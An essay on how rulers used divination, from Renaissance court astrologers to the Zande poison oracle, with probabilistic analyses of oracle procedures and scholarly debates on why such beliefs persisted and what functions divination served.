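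Nostradamus was less guarded in private. In 1564 Catherine visited him with her son Charles IX, and wrote to Constable Montmorency, the head of the army, that Nostradamus had promised the king would live as long as the constable, who would reach ninety. Montmorency died at 74 and Charles at 23, but the people who made Nostradamus famous remembered his verse about the lions instead of this failed prediction.

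In one legend about Cosimo Ruggieri, a Florentine at Catherine de' Medici's court, a magic mirror shows her how long each of her sons will reign. In another, he warns her to beware of Saint-Germain, so she moves out of that parish and then dies attended by a priest of that name. According to the historical record, Catherine wrote to a prosecutor in 1574, when the authorities were investigating a plot at court, to find out whether Ruggieri had made a wax figure to harm the king. A court sentenced him to the galleys, but he was soon free and later held an abbey. Catherine evidently feared what he could do, and perhaps for that reason preferred to have him on her side.

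In England, the career of the mathematician and astrologer John Dee also began with a prosecution. He was arrested in 1555, under Queen Mary, on charges that included calculating her horoscope and that of her sister Elizabeth. After Mary died, Elizabeth's favourite Robert Dudley asked Dee to choose a lucky day for Elizabeth's coronation, which took place on 15 January 1559. Historians know about the request from Dee himself, who described it more than thirty years later in an appeal for money. There is no good reason to doubt him, but he was listing every service he had done the queen.

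Elizabeth liked to consult Dee but did not let him make policy. In 1583 he recommended that England correct its calendar, as Catholic countries had just done. The government's own experts broadly agreed with him, and anyone could check his advice against the sun. The bishops could not fault his calculations, but they objected to the change, and England kept the old calendar until 1752. Modern popular books claim that Dee was a secret agent who signed his letters 007, but there is no sound evidence for this.

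Dee also believed he was talking to angels through his assistant Edward Kelley, who looked into a crystal and reported what he saw and heard. Only Kelley could see the angels, so Dee depended on him as a ruler might depend on a single diviner. In 1584 Dee told Emperor Rudolf II in Prague that an angel had rebuked the emperor for his sins. Rudolf listened politely, but two years later he expelled both men under pressure from the pope's envoys.

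### What Kepler would not tell the emperor

Johannes Kepler became Rudolf's imperial mathematician in 1601. According to a history of astronomy quoted in Patheos' *16th-17th Century Astronomers Loved Astrology (Part Two)*, he and his predecessor Tycho Brahe had financial support because people thought they cast the best horoscopes. In 1610 Kepler published a book warning critics of astrology not to discard the good in it along with the bad. He thought that the angles between planets affected the weather and people's temperaments, but he rejected most of other astrologers' detailed rules.

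By then Rudolf was losing his lands to his brother Matthias. He turned for help to his relative Leopold, a bishop, who brought an army of mercenaries to Prague in February 1611. According to The Analog Antiquarian's *The Harmony of the World* (2026), Leopold had promised the mercenaries Protestant gold to loot, and chaos followed. That spring Kepler wrote to a nobleman at court that in such a crisis a clever astrologer could do enormous harm by playing on a monarch's credulity, and that he was trying to prevent this from happening to Rudolf. He wanted astrology kept out of the council and out of the heads of the emperor's advisers.

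The same letter shows that Kepler was willing to mislead others. Rudolf's opponents had consulted him before Matthias took the crown of Bohemia from Rudolf in May, and he had told them that the stars favoured Rudolf and threatened Matthias. He would not say so to Rudolf, who might have become overconfident and neglected his remaining chances. Kepler had worked out what each listener would do with a forecast and chosen his words accordingly. He did it out of loyalty, but a disloyal astrologer would have needed the same skill, and Rudolf could not have told the two apart.

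Kepler was franker with Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman who became the emperor's leading general in the Thirty Years War. In 1608 an intermediary asked Kepler for a horoscope without naming the client, although Kepler seems to have known who it was. Kepler described an ambitious, restless man who would win high honours and make dangerous enemies. Wallenstein noted in the margins where events had come earlier or later than predicted, and in 1624 he asked for a corrected and more detailed version. Few clients compared forecasts with events in this way, but Wallenstein used the differences to adjust the chart and took the errors as a reason to ask for a better horoscope.

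Kepler revised Wallenstein's horoscope but refused to answer questions such as how Wallenstein would die. He held that the stars acted together with a person's character and circumstances, and that nobody could read particular events from them. The new forecast ended with terrible disorders in the land in March 1634. Officers loyal to the emperor murdered Wallenstein that February. Some writers count the forecast as a success, but Kepler had not predicted a murder, and Germany had been at war for sixteen years.

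Kepler entered Wallenstein's service in 1628. Wallenstein valued Kepler's calculations of planetary positions and took them to other astrologers, who were readier to interpret them, so he could get an answer even if Kepler refused to give one.

### The death of Urban VIII, fourteen years early

Popes condemned astrology and used it. Julius II chose the day for starting the new St Peter's on astrological advice, and Paul III made his grandson a cardinal at 14 after consulting the astrologer Luca Gaurico. Rutkin traces the church's censorship of astrology through the indexes of prohibited books from 1557 and a papal bull (a formal decree) of 1586. Urban VIII, elected in 1623, believed firmly in astrology. In 1628, when forecasters were linking eclipses to his death, he and the philosopher Tommaso Campanella shut themselves in a sealed room and lit lamps and torches to represent the planets,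 so that he would be under a healthier sky. Esarhaddon had dealt with a similar threat by putting another man in danger in his place.

Orazio Morandi, abbot of Santa Prassede in Rome, had a well-stocked library that drew cardinals, the sculptor Bernini and Galileo. In May 1630 he predicted that a solar eclipse would soon kill Pope Urban VIII. The Conversation explains his technique, *prorogation*, in which the astrologer finds two planets in the birth chart, the "giver of life" and the "giver of years", counting the sun and moon as planets. If the sun gives the years, a good position can mean a life of 120 years and a bad one only 19, and other parts of the chart then alter the total. Morandi chose the sun as Urban's giver of life and thought the pope, who was 62, lucky to have survived past the age of seven.

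Dooley (2002) traces the effects of the forecast in *Morandi's Last Prophecy and the End of Renaissance Politics*. Writers of clandestine newsletters picked it up, and Spanish cardinals hurried towards Rome for an election. Urban reportedly heard the news first from Cardinal Richelieu, France's chief minister. He had Morandi arrested, and the court added charges of circulating prohibited books and political intrigue. Morandi died in prison on 7 November 1630. The doctor certified a fever and insisted there were no signs of poison, but a Roman diarist was sure that someone had poisoned his food. Dooley notes that the names of high officials had begun to come up at the trial. A catalogue summary at the Austrian Academy of Sciences calls assassination probable, but no one has proved it.

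Dooley asks why Morandi, a clever man with so much to lose, took such a risk. Part of the answer may lie in the odds. Suppose a man of 62 had one chance in twenty of dying within the year. An astrologer who predicted his death would probably be wrong, but if he told only friends, they would forget a wrong forecast, while a correct one would make him the most famous astrologer in Europe. Morandi lost this protection when the newsletters made his forecast public before the date had passed.

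In 1631 Pope Urban VIII issued a bull that made it punishable by death to predict the life or death of the reigning pope, or of his relatives to the third degree. Urban died in 1644, fourteen years later than the Spanish cardinals had expected.

### Almanacs in the English Civil War

England's rulers also punished forecasts about themselves, and a law of 1581 made it a felony to calculate how long Elizabeth I would live. According to TheCollector's *Why Royal Assassination Plots Forced European Monarchs to Outlaw Astrology*, such laws also had an economic motive, because merchants who expected a monarch's death hoarded goods and raised prices. By the time Charles I and Parliament went to war in 1642, control of the press had collapsed, and astrologers could publish almost anything their own side would tolerate.

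William Lilly wrote almanacs for Parliament and George Wharton wrote them for the king. In May 1645 Wharton announced that the stars favoured the march Charles had just begun from Oxford. Lilly answered that Parliament would win if it fought in June, and on 14 June its army destroyed the king's at Naseby. This made Lilly famous, although one of the two astrologers was bound to be right, since each had promised his own side victory. By 1649 Lilly was selling nearly 30,000 almanacs a year, and Parliament's leaders had given him money and a pension.

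The two men now wrote for soldiers and taxpayers, whose confidence each side needed, instead of advising a ruler in private. In 1648 Lilly and a colleague went to the siege of Colchester to assure Parliament's troops that the town would soon fall. Charles's supporters also trusted Lilly's skill. According to his autobiography, the royalist agent Jane Whorwood asked him where the king should hide if he escaped from captivity, and he recommended Essex. Charles went instead to the Isle of Wight, where the governor imprisoned him.

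Parliament had tolerated Lilly, but in 1652 he forecast that it would soon fall, and its members had him arrested. Cromwell and his soldiers expelled them the following April. Lilly may have reached his forecast by listening to the army's complaints.

### Why the courts stopped asking

By 1700 few rulers in western Europe still kept an astrologer. Kepler's astronomy had not disproved astrology, though science is the popular explanation for the change. His tables of 1627 gave astrologers better planetary positions than they had ever had, and a horoscope works the same way whether the sun or the Earth is at the centre. TheCollector's *How Johannes Kepler Accidentally Destroyed the Science of Astrology* claims that he disproved the influence of the stars by showing that planets move in ellipses, but the shape of an orbit does not show this. Ottoman sultans kept their chief astrologer into the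 twentieth century, long after European astronomy had reached Istanbul.

Science damaged astrology indirectly. At universities such as Pavia, students had learned astrology as part of medicine, alongside a physics in which the heavens governed change on Earth. As natural philosophers gave up that physics during the seventeenth century, astrologers could no longer explain how planets could affect people, and universities later stopped teaching astrology. Court doctors who had never studied it were unlikely to recommend it to their princes.

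Censorship seems to have mattered mainly in Catholic countries. The Conversation reports that after 1630 many astrologers were no longer willing to forecast a pope's death, and Dooley thinks the Morandi case hurt astrology itself. But Roman emperors had banned forecasts for centuries while clients went on paying for them. In England astrologers flourished when censorship collapsed, but still lost their standing among educated people within two generations.

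Satire is also a doubtful cause of astrology's decline, because people had mocked astrologers long before. Girolamo Cardano, a sixteenth-century mathematician who cast horoscopes himself, ridiculed astrologers who sold answers to single questions and led their clients to disaster, as Cooley recounts. Milan's elite went on buying horoscopes, including his. Jonathan Swift did more damage in 1708 by predicting under a false name that the almanac-maker John Partridge would die on 29 March, then announcing the death and ignoring Partridge's protests that he was alive. But educated readers were by then ready to laugh at astrology, so the joke probably spread existing disbelief.

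The loss of patrons explains more. Dooley argues that once astrologers were trading predictions for favours, people came to see forecasts as merchandise, and that other disciplines could offer more certainty, perhaps at lower cost. Wharton and Lilly must have strengthened that impression, since readers could guess each man's forecast from his politics. Rulers still wanted mathematicians, but increasingly for maps, fortifications and navigation, where mistakes soon became obvious.

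Charles II of England still asked for astrological advice on a speech to Parliament in the 1670s. In 1675 he founded an observatory at Greenwich to improve the star tables that sailors needed to find their position. His astronomer, John Flamsteed, drew up a horoscope for the moment the builders laid the foundation stone, as al-Mansur's astrologers had for Baghdad, and copied beside it a line from the Roman poet Horace, "Could you keep from laughing, friends?"

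## The Azande poison oracle and how belief survives failed answers

Two centuries after most of western Europe's rulers gave up their astrologers, princes in Central Africa still consulted oracles, and an anthropologist could observe the practice in daily use. The Azande (singular Zande) live on the watershed between the Nile and the Congo, in what is now South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. The colonial government of the Sudan hired E. E. Evans-Pritchard to survey its peoples, and he spent twenty months among the Azande on three expeditions between 1926 and 1930, according to Research in Estonia's *The theory of dyadic morality explains the logic of zande witchcraft* (2020). He published *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* in 1937.

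Eva Gillies's introduction to *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (2005), the Portuguese translation of Evans-Pritchard's abridged edition, describes Zande politics. One dynasty, the Avongara, ruled several separate kingdoms, and the kings' sons and brothers governed most of the provinces. British forces killed King Gbudwe in 1905, and a district commissioner took his place. The new courts refused to accept oracles as evidence. Evans-Pritchard therefore saw how households used the oracle, but he relied on what people told him about its role in the king's justice. The older men remembered Gbudwe's reign as a golden age.

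### Poison, fowls and questions

The Azande attributed every death to murder, usually by witchcraft, which they thought was a substance in the witch's belly that could harm a neighbour from a distance. No one could witness such a crime, so they consulted *benge* to find the culprit. *Benge* was a red powder made from a forest creeper, and a chemist in England later found that it resembled strychnine. They mixed it with water, squeezed the liquid into a chicken's beak and asked a question that the bird's death or survival would answer.

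Consulting the oracle took two people. A photograph from 1927 or 1928, catalogued in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, shows an operator named Bandutua stirring the poison with a brush. The questioner sat nearby and spoke to the poison. They met in the bush, away from the houses, to keep the session secret and to avoid witches and people who had broken taboos. Azande believed that the poison listened, and they preferred to give it to young chickens because a full-grown one might die before the poison had heard the whole case.

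Suppose a husband suspects his neighbour of sleeping with his wife. The questioner gives poison to a fowl and tells the poison to kill it if the neighbour is guilty and spare it if he is innocent. If the fowl dies, the questioner gives poison to a second one and reverses the condition, telling the poison to spare it if the first answer was true. The verdict stands only if one fowl dies and the other lives. If both die or both live, the answers contradict each other, and the questioner has to ask again another time.

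Access to the oracle depended on wealth, sex and position in the household. A consultation required fowls and poison, but few households had more than a dozen adult fowls and many had none, and the poison came from the forests of the Belgian Congo. Consulting the oracle was a privilege of married men who headed households. A young man needed his father or uncle to ask for him, and a poor man might persuade a relative or the prince's deputy to do so. Husbands regularly asked the oracle about their wives' fidelity, but women were not allowed near it and could not ask questions of their own.

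### The prince's oracle

When somebody died, the relatives used their own oracle to identify the witch, then submitted the name to the prince. If his oracle confirmed it, the case was closed, and custom fixed the compensation. A man accused of adultery could demand a test called *ngbu*, in which he chose a respected man from the prince's court, who put the question to his own oracle on the prince's behalf. Diviners and the rubbing-board, a small wooden device that a man could carry, gave quicker and cheaper answers, but nobody could seek vengeance for a death on those answers alone.

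Princes also consulted the oracle about wars, the appointment of governors and, by the 1920s, what the British district commissioner would do next. Two or three official operators served a prince, and Evans-Pritchard stresses how much depended on the man who asked the questions. The questioner often worked alone and could ruin any of the prince's subjects by reporting a false verdict. Revealing the verdicts of the prince's oracle was among the worst offences a courtier could commit, so few people could catch the questioner lying.

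The anthropologist David Zeitlyn points out in *Spiders In and Out of Court* that the king's oracle was the same kind as everyone else's and used the same technique. Its verdicts were final because they had the king's authority. An appeal could end a quarrel and gave some protection against a cheating accuser, but it was no more likely than the first hearing to find the truth.

### What two chickens can tell

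Let *q* be the probability that a dose kills a fowl, and assume that the fowls die or survive independently of each other and of the question. A valid guilty verdict requires the first fowl to die and the second to survive, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). A valid innocent verdict requires the reverse, which is equally likely. Once contradictory pairs are discarded, the accused therefore has an even chance of being found guilty or innocent, whether the poison is strong or weak.

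The mathematician John von Neumann recommended the same procedure in 1951 for getting fair results from a biased coin. It protected Azande from being misled by a biased poison. If a poison killed nine fowls in ten, a single test would indicate guilt nine times in ten, whether it was about the suspected neighbour or anybody else.

The drawback was that many pairs of tests contradicted themselves. At *q* = 0.5, half of all pairs give a valid answer and the rest contradict themselves. At *q* = 0.9, 82 per cent are contradictory. Evans-Pritchard writes that fowls recovered about as often as they died, so anyone who regularly used the second test must have seen the oracle contradict itself many times.

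"Guilty" and "innocent" are equally likely only if both fowls face the same risk of dying. If an operator gives the first fowl a dose that kills 70 per cent of the time and the second a lighter dose that kills 30 per cent of the time, "guilty" comes up in 49 pairs out of 100 and "innocent" in nine. An operator who picked a bigger bird for the second test would get a similar effect, even without intending to cheat.

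Whoever drew up the list of suspects had even more influence. Azande looked for witches among their enemies. If grieving relatives put names to the oracle one at a time, each with an even chance of a "guilty" verdict, and stopped at the first "guilty", the first person on the list would be accused half the time and the fifth one time in 32.

### Why failures did not count against the oracle

Azande saw the contradictions and had explanations ready. When an oracle gave inconsistent answers, or events later seemed to prove it wrong, they might conclude that:

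- somebody had gathered the wrong kind of creeper
- the poison was too old, or the sun had made it too strong
- the operator or the owner had broken a taboo on food or sex
- a witch or sorcerer had interfered
- ghosts, or the owners of the forest where the creeper grew, were angry.

Some of these explanations are sensible. Poison does vary, and a chemist with inconsistent results would also suspect the sample. But most of them rely on the beliefs that the oracle was supposed to serve. If the Azande blame a witch for spoiling the poison, they can take the failure as further evidence that witches exist. This is secondary elaboration, and the Greeks did much the same at Delphi when they blamed a bribed priestess and went on trusting Apollo.

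Azande also tested suspect poison with questions to which they knew the answer. A man might ask the poison to kill the fowl if he was going to spear the moon that day, and if the fowl died, he concluded that the poison was bad. Croesus tested his oracles in the same way, but he was prepared to reject an oracle that failed, whereas a Zande threw away only that packet of poison. If *q* is 0.5, a useless packet passes one such test half the time and is then trusted more than before.

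Later events could not refute many of the oracle's verdicts. When the oracle named the witch behind an illness, a messenger laid a fowl's wing in front of the accused, who blew water over it and said he wished the patient well. Most people recover from most illnesses, so the ritual usually seemed to work and the oracle to have named the right man. If the patient died, the Azande could explain that the witch had been insincere or that a second witch had joined in. When the oracle warned against a journey, the traveller stayed at home and never learned whether the road had been safe.

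When relatives used magic to avenge a death, they waited for somebody else to die, asked the oracle whether the magic had killed him, and then regarded the case as settled. This second man's family believed that he was the innocent victim of a witch and began a vengeance of their own. Zeitlyn notes that only the princes and the king were aware of such contradictions, because both families brought their verdicts to court. A prince had no reason to mention them, since doing so would have discredited his own justice.

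Other diviners make use of contradictory answers. The Mambila of Cameroon and Nigeria put yes-or-no questions to spiders and read the answers from how the spiders disturb marked leaves. Zeitlyn's *Professor Garfinkel Visits the Soothsayers* describes how Mambila diviners treat contradictory answers as a reason to explore possibilities that the question left out. He compares this with an experiment by the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, published in 1962, in which students asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. A table of random numbers had fixed the answers in advance. The students found advice in them anyway, and when two answers clashed, they looked for a reason the counsellor might have meant both.

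### Science, excuses and other people's standards

*The Debate Over the Rationality of Magic* contrasts Evans-Pritchard's book with the older habit of dismissing "primitive" beliefs as irrational. He set out to show that the oracle made sense within Zande life. He kept a supply of the poison, ran his household by the oracle's verdicts, and found this as satisfactory a way of managing his affairs as any other he knew, partly because his neighbours accepted decisions based on the oracle. But he was certain that witches, as Azande conceived them, did not exist. He thought Azande reasoned very well within their beliefs but could not reason against them, because they had no other terms to think in.

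The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the Azande in the 1950s to argue that scientists protect their beliefs much as the Azande do. They answer objections one at a time, using the rest of the theory to answer each one, and give rival ideas no chance to develop. His best example is Svante Arrhenius's 1887 theory of how salts and acids break up in water. It failed from the start for common salt, but for more than thirty years chemists listed the discrepancies in textbooks as "anomalies of strong electrolytes" without doubting the theory.

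The parallel is good but limited, because chemists had measured the anomalies and recorded them in textbooks, where any student could find them. Peter Debye and Erich Hückel explained them with a new theory in 1923. No Zande had a list of the oracle's contradictions, and the closest equivalent was the prince's memory.

In "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), the philosopher Peter Winch argued that Evans-Pritchard was wrong to measure Zande beliefs against a reality that only science describes, because what counts as real or as a contradiction depends on the way of life in which people use those words. His main example was the Zande belief that a man inherits witchcraft from his father. Since a clan consists of men related through their fathers, one proven witch should make all its men witches, yet Azande never drew that conclusion. Evans-Pritchard saw a contradiction that did not interest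 them. Winch replied that the European was mistaken to push their ideas towards a theory they had never wanted.

Winch's argument is more convincing about clans than about the oracle. Azande didn't need a general theory of who was a witch, only to know whether a particular neighbour was harming a particular patient at the time. But a man who paid compensation for adultery did so because of a claim about what he had done, and that claim was true or false in his own terms as well as in Winch's. Azande also threw away poison that gave a wrong answer about the moon, which shows that they cared whether its answers were right.

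Robin Horton, an anthropologist who worked in Nigeria, argued in 1967 that African religious thought does the same job as scientific theory, since both look for hidden causes behind scattered events. The important difference, he thought, was that people in a traditional society know of no developed alternative to their theory. Giving it up would leave them with nothing, so they protect it with excuses, whereas scientists, who have seen theories replaced, eventually take too many excuses as a sign that something is wrong. By the 1920s Azande did have an alternative in the British courts, and Evans-Pritchard reports that accusing husbands and accused men both thought it worse. Horton could answer that the courts offered no rival account of who had caused a death, but only refused to hear the question.

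The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner objected to charitable interpretation. He wrote in 1962 that an interpreter determined to find every belief sensible in its context will miss the cases in which a belief is confused and the confusion is useful to somebody. His example was the holy men of the Moroccan Atlas. Their followers believed that God chose which men were holy, but the followers' own behaviour decided it. He later argued against Winch that societies quarrel over their standards and replace them, so the advice to judge a society by its own standards doesn't settle which ones to use. His point about useful confusion fits the poison oracle rather well, because the older married men who could afford the fowls had the most to gain from everybody's trust in it.

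Evans-Pritchard may also have made Zande beliefs look tidier than they were. In *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later*, Geschiere contrasts Evans-Pritchard's picture of a system that brought order with recent studies of witchcraft, which stress uncertainty and disorder. He adds that anthropologists in Evans-Pritchard's day were anxious to show, against Western prejudice, that other cultures were coherent.

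### Counting the successes

Most anthropologists sided against Horton. Hong quotes Horton's admission that more scholars were offended by his thesis than agreed with it. Hong also quotes a recent objection from the anthropologist Martin Holbraad that if divination is a technique for getting information, it is "an astonishingly bad one". Holbraad concludes that diviners cannot be trying to get information. But people can want accurate information and be wrong about where to find it. Hong suspects that scholars avoid this explanation partly because it seems to accuse the people they study of irrationality.

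He and a colleague tried to show how sensible people could make such a mistake. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, report four months of fieldwork among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples of south-west China. Of 76 villagers they interviewed, 96 per cent thought some diviners were better than others. They also asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works. The average answer was 64 per cent of the time, and 9 per cent of the adults said never. Answers did not vary with age, sex or schooling. People compared a diviner's mistakes to a doctor's, as Cicero's brother Quintus had done in defending divination.

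Yi villagers even check one diviner against another. The first diviner reads the bubbles around an egg yolk in water to decide which animal a sick person should sacrifice to a spirit. A client who doubts the answer takes it to a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client repeats the process until he gets a favourable sign. The procedure can rule out a chicken or a pig, but it never leads the client to conclude that the cracks have nothing to do with the illness.

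Hong and Henrich then simulated a population whose members learn how well a method works from their own experience, other people's reports and what they see others do. The method succeeded one time in ten, by chance. When the simulated people started with a strong belief in it, they ended up estimating its success rate at 34 per cent on average. The more failures were hidden, the higher their estimates rose. Estimates also rose when the benefit was large and the cost small, because a sick man will pay for a chicken even if he has little faith in the method, and neighbours who see him pay may take him for a believer.

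The Yi figure does not require much concealment. Suppose half of all patients recover whatever anyone sacrifices, and people fail to mention 44 per cent of the cases in which the patient did not. Out of every 100 patients, people would then hear of 50 successes and 28 failures, a success rate of 64 per cent. The recoveries are real, but nobody hears about the patients who recovered without a diviner, and without them the success rate cannot show whether divination helps.

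The simulation shows that these mechanisms could produce such beliefs, not that they did so in Sichuan, let alone among the Azande. Hong and Henrich chose the success rate and the amount of concealment themselves. Their sample of 47 was small, and their question to the Yi combined divination with magic, using a Chinese word that also means superstition. They suspect that villagers played down their belief in front of a Han Chinese interviewer from the United States.

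Newer work looks more at how people judge the results. Amar Annus, in a paper covered by Research in Estonia, explains much of Zande witchcraft by the psychological theory that people who see someone suffer look for an agent who meant the harm. That would help explain why relatives asked the oracle which neighbour was responsible rather than whether anyone was. Hong and Henrich (2025), in *Instrumentality, empiricism, and rationality in Nuosu divination*, return to the Yi of Sichuan, many of whom call themselves Nuosu, and argue that practitioners there evaluate outcomes and refine their methods over time. Such refinement may sort careful diviners from careless ones, but it would still lack a comparison with patients who consulted nobody.

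## What divination does for those who use it: chance, blame and legitimacy

Hong and Henrich treat divination as a mistake: people want accurate answers and overrate a method that cannot supply them. Other scholars have looked for benefits of divination that do not depend on its answers being accurate. If they are right, a king could have gained from reading a sheep's liver without learning anything about the future.

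### Cracks in a caribou's shoulder blade

The Naskapi of Labrador and northern Quebec lived on caribou, fish and small game, and a failed hunt could mean hunger or death. To decide where to look for game, they heated an animal's shoulder blade over coals and read the cracks and burnt spots as a map. In 1957 the anthropologist Omar Khayyam Moore argued that this helped them because the cracks had nothing to do with where they had hunted before. Shallit's *Randomized Algorithms in “Primitive” Cultures* quotes his reasoning that animals become wary in places where people hunt often, so hunters with regular habits warn their prey. People find it very hard to behave irregularly by effort alone, and reading the bone made the hunters' choices less regular.

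Suppose a caribou hunter can go to either of two valleys. If the herd is in the valley he chooses, his chance of a kill is 0.8 in valley A and 0.4 in valley B. If he always goes to A, the herd learns to stay in B and he gets nothing. If he goes to A with probability *p*, his chance of a kill is 0.8*p* when the herd is in A and 0.4(1 − *p*) when it is in B. A herd that has learned his habits will settle wherever his chance is lower, so he does best by making the two chances equal, which happens when *p* is one-third. He then succeeds about 27 per cent of the time wherever the herd goes. An even split guarantees him only 20 per cent, because the herd can stay in B. He should go less often to the better valley because each visit there is twice as dangerous to the caribou, so fewer visits are enough to keep them away.

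For this to work, the bone has to point to A one time in three, and nothing about burning bone makes it do so. If it pointed to A four times in five, the herd could stay in B and the hunter would succeed only 8 per cent of the time. Randomising can also lower the hunter's success if the caribou take no notice of hunters. If they spend 60 per cent of their time in valley A because the grazing is better, a hunter who always goes there succeeds 48 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent if he follows the one-in-three rule.

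Vollweiler and Sanchez (1983), in *Divination: "Adaptive" From Whose Perspective?*, disputed Moore's facts. They argued that the hunters did not randomise, that caribou numbers do not rise and fall with hunting, and that people steer divination towards their own choices, intentionally or not. The argument about numbers is the weakest, because herds could avoid hunted valleys while their total stayed the same. The argument about steering is more damaging. The ethnographer Frank Speck wrote that the reader's imagination found rivers, lakes, trails and animals in the burn marks, so a hunter who already suspected that the caribou were by the northern lake could find that lake there.

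Machinamenta's *Randomization as an advantage in divination* (2019) repeats Moore's idea, quoting it from *The Secret of Our Success* by Joseph Henrich, who co-authored Hong's study of the Yi. Henrich adds that the hunters held the bone in an orientation fixed beforehand, which would have limited their freedom to find what they wanted, though someone still had to decide which marks mattered.

The theory also applies to only some of the questions these peoples asked. According to The Field Museum's *shoulder blade*, a catalogue note on bones that Speck collected, the Montagnais, close relatives of the Naskapi, consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters as well as hunting. Being unpredictable could not help them with the weather, which does not respond to people's habits.

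Looking for trails in a burnt bone may also have helped experienced hunters draw on their years of watching caribou. Hong describes a theory by the classicist Peter Struck that ancient divination let people express things they knew without knowing how they knew them. If this was true of the hunters, experienced ones should have read the bones better than novices, whereas on Moore's theory it should have made no difference who read them.

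For a ruler, an enemy army takes the place of the herd. An enemy cannot foresee the marks on a liver, so a king who marches only after a good reading is harder to ambush. Astrology makes a ruler easier to predict, because an enemy with the same books can work out the lucky hours, as Ludovico Sforza's rivals might have done. Ottoman sultans nonetheless had astrologers time their campaigns, so they were probably not trying to be unpredictable.

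### Birds and rice plots in Borneo

The anthropologist Michael Dove made a related argument about the Kantu', rice farmers in Indonesian Borneo who clear new plots in the forest and take omens from birds when choosing a site. The birds know nothing about the coming season, but in Dove's account the omens lead households to farm in different places, when they might otherwise all copy whatever worked last year.

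Suppose crops fail on low ground in a wet year and on hillsides in a dry one, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. If ten households all plant on the same ground, the whole village loses its harvest half the time. If each household follows its own bird omens, and each is equally likely to end up on either ground, all ten choose the same one only about once in 500 years. Each household is still as likely to lose its crop, but it will nearly always have neighbours with rice.

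Dove's explanation does not require an opponent who learns, so it avoids one of the main objections to Moore's. It does still require households to follow the birds rather than their own preferences. If the plots of Kantu' households turned out to be no more varied than those of farmers who ignore omens, that would count against Dove.

A king gets little of this benefit. Ten households that each follow their own omen spread their risk, but a king who sends his whole army to one place because of a single liver omen exposes everyone to the same risk. He could spread the risk only by letting his governors take their own omens and act on them, which few kings would have allowed.

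### Choices that would give offence

In 1963 George Park proposed that divination lets people make choices that would otherwise cause a quarrel. One of his examples, which Hong summarises, is choosing where to build a house. By picking a site, a man also decides whether to stay among his relatives or leave them. If he announces that he is moving away from his brothers, they will want to know what they have done wrong. If a diviner picks the distant site, the man can leave without accusing them of anything. Hong writes that divination "depersonalizes" the decision.

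Some diviners seem to have aimed for answers that people could accept. Victor Turner, who worked among the Ndembu of what is now Zambia, reported that diviners there studied their clients' responses for clues to tensions in the group, then reached an answer that suited most of those present.

This agreement may harm the minority. Hong quotes an account of the Shona in Zimbabwe, where a family that blames an illness or a death on witchcraft may collect a piece of cloth or a string of beads from every woman in the village. A diviner returns only the token of the woman he finds guilty, so nobody in the village has to accuse her. When she recognises her token, she knows that she cannot stay. She can demand a second diviner, but if he agrees with the first, her husband sends her back to her family and asks to dissolve the marriage.

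Park's theory suggests that a ruler might want a god's approval before a war so that, if he loses, he can say he did what the god advised. Croesus tried this when he sent his chains to Delphi, but the Pythia told him the mistake was his. If rulers consulted for this reason, we would expect them to do so in front of witnesses, before decisions that might go badly, and to bring up the answer afterwards. Consultation also created new grounds for blame. Pleistoanax's enemies traced every Spartan setback to the oracle that had brought him home, and the Romans condemned Claudius Pulcher partly because he had ignored the omen from his sacred chickens.

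### Waiting for a good sign

A commander may also want a reason to wait. Hong quotes the historian Lisa Raphals, who found that Greek and Chinese armies kept repeating their divination on campaign, even after the state had decided to fight. She argues that if generals had only wanted to reassure their troops, they would have stopped at the first good answer. This is reasonable evidence that they wanted guidance, though soldiers might have needed reassurance again as the enemy moved closer.

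Hong notes that some historians have suggested Greek generals manipulated omens to attack at the best moment. The most famous delay over omens came at Plataea in 479 BC, in the final land battle against the Persians in Greece. Herodotus reports that Persian archers were killing Spartans as they sheltered behind their shields, while the Spartan commander, Pausanias, sacrificed repeatedly without a good result. The omens became favourable just after he prayed to Hera, and the Spartans charged and won.

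Pausanias may have been waiting for the Persians to crowd forward into reach. If so, the omens gave him an excuse for delay that soldiers under fire would accept, when they might not have accepted an order to wait until the enemy came closer. But the story also fits a commander who was afraid to attack without the gods' approval. The two explanations differ on whether he would have attacked if a perfect opening had come while the signs were still bad.

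In 413 BC, the Athenian general Nicias and his army were ready to abandon the siege of Syracuse, in Sicily, when there was an eclipse of the moon. Thucydides writes that most of the Athenians wanted to wait, and that Nicias, who was too devoted to divination, refused even to discuss leaving until the army had waited the 27 days that the diviners advised. The Syracusans used the time to trap his fleet, then destroyed the army and executed him.

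Nicias had a motive for delay, since he had earlier opposed a retreat partly because he expected the Athenians to put him on trial for it. But a leader who only wants a pretext should drop it once waiting becomes more dangerous than leaving, and Nicias kept to his 27 days while the danger grew.

### Quarrels that need an ending

The economist Peter Leeson has argued that oracles can settle petty disputes whether or not their answers are true. Suppose two neighbours both claim a fruit tree worth 10 to each of them. If one insists and the other gives way, the first gets 10 and the second nothing. If both give way, they share it and get 5 each. If both insist, they fight, and each loses 5. With nothing to guide them, the only stable pattern that treats them alike is for each to insist half the time. They then fight one time in four, and each gains 2.5 on average.

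Now suppose they ask an oracle that is equally likely to favour either. If both obey it, they never fight and each gains 5 on average. Neither does better by disobeying, because a loser who insists anyway meets a neighbour who also insists, and loses 5 instead of nothing. The odds need not be exactly even, because a neighbour gains by asking as long as he has more than one chance in four of winning. The Azande's paired test would have kept the odds roughly even whatever the strength of the poison. A coin would work as well in this example, but a loser who believes in the oracle thinks the tree was never his, so he has less reason to come back at night and cut it down.

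Leeson's argument works best when stakes are small and both sides would accept either answer. It works less well for a throne, because a defeated claimant may expect to be killed and have little to lose by fighting. When the Spartans asked Delphi whether Demaratus was a king's son, the answer gave them a king they could agree on, but it led Demaratus to defect to the Persians. Cleomenes had also fixed the answer beforehand, and an oracle that one side controls settles a dispute only while the other side doesn't know about it.

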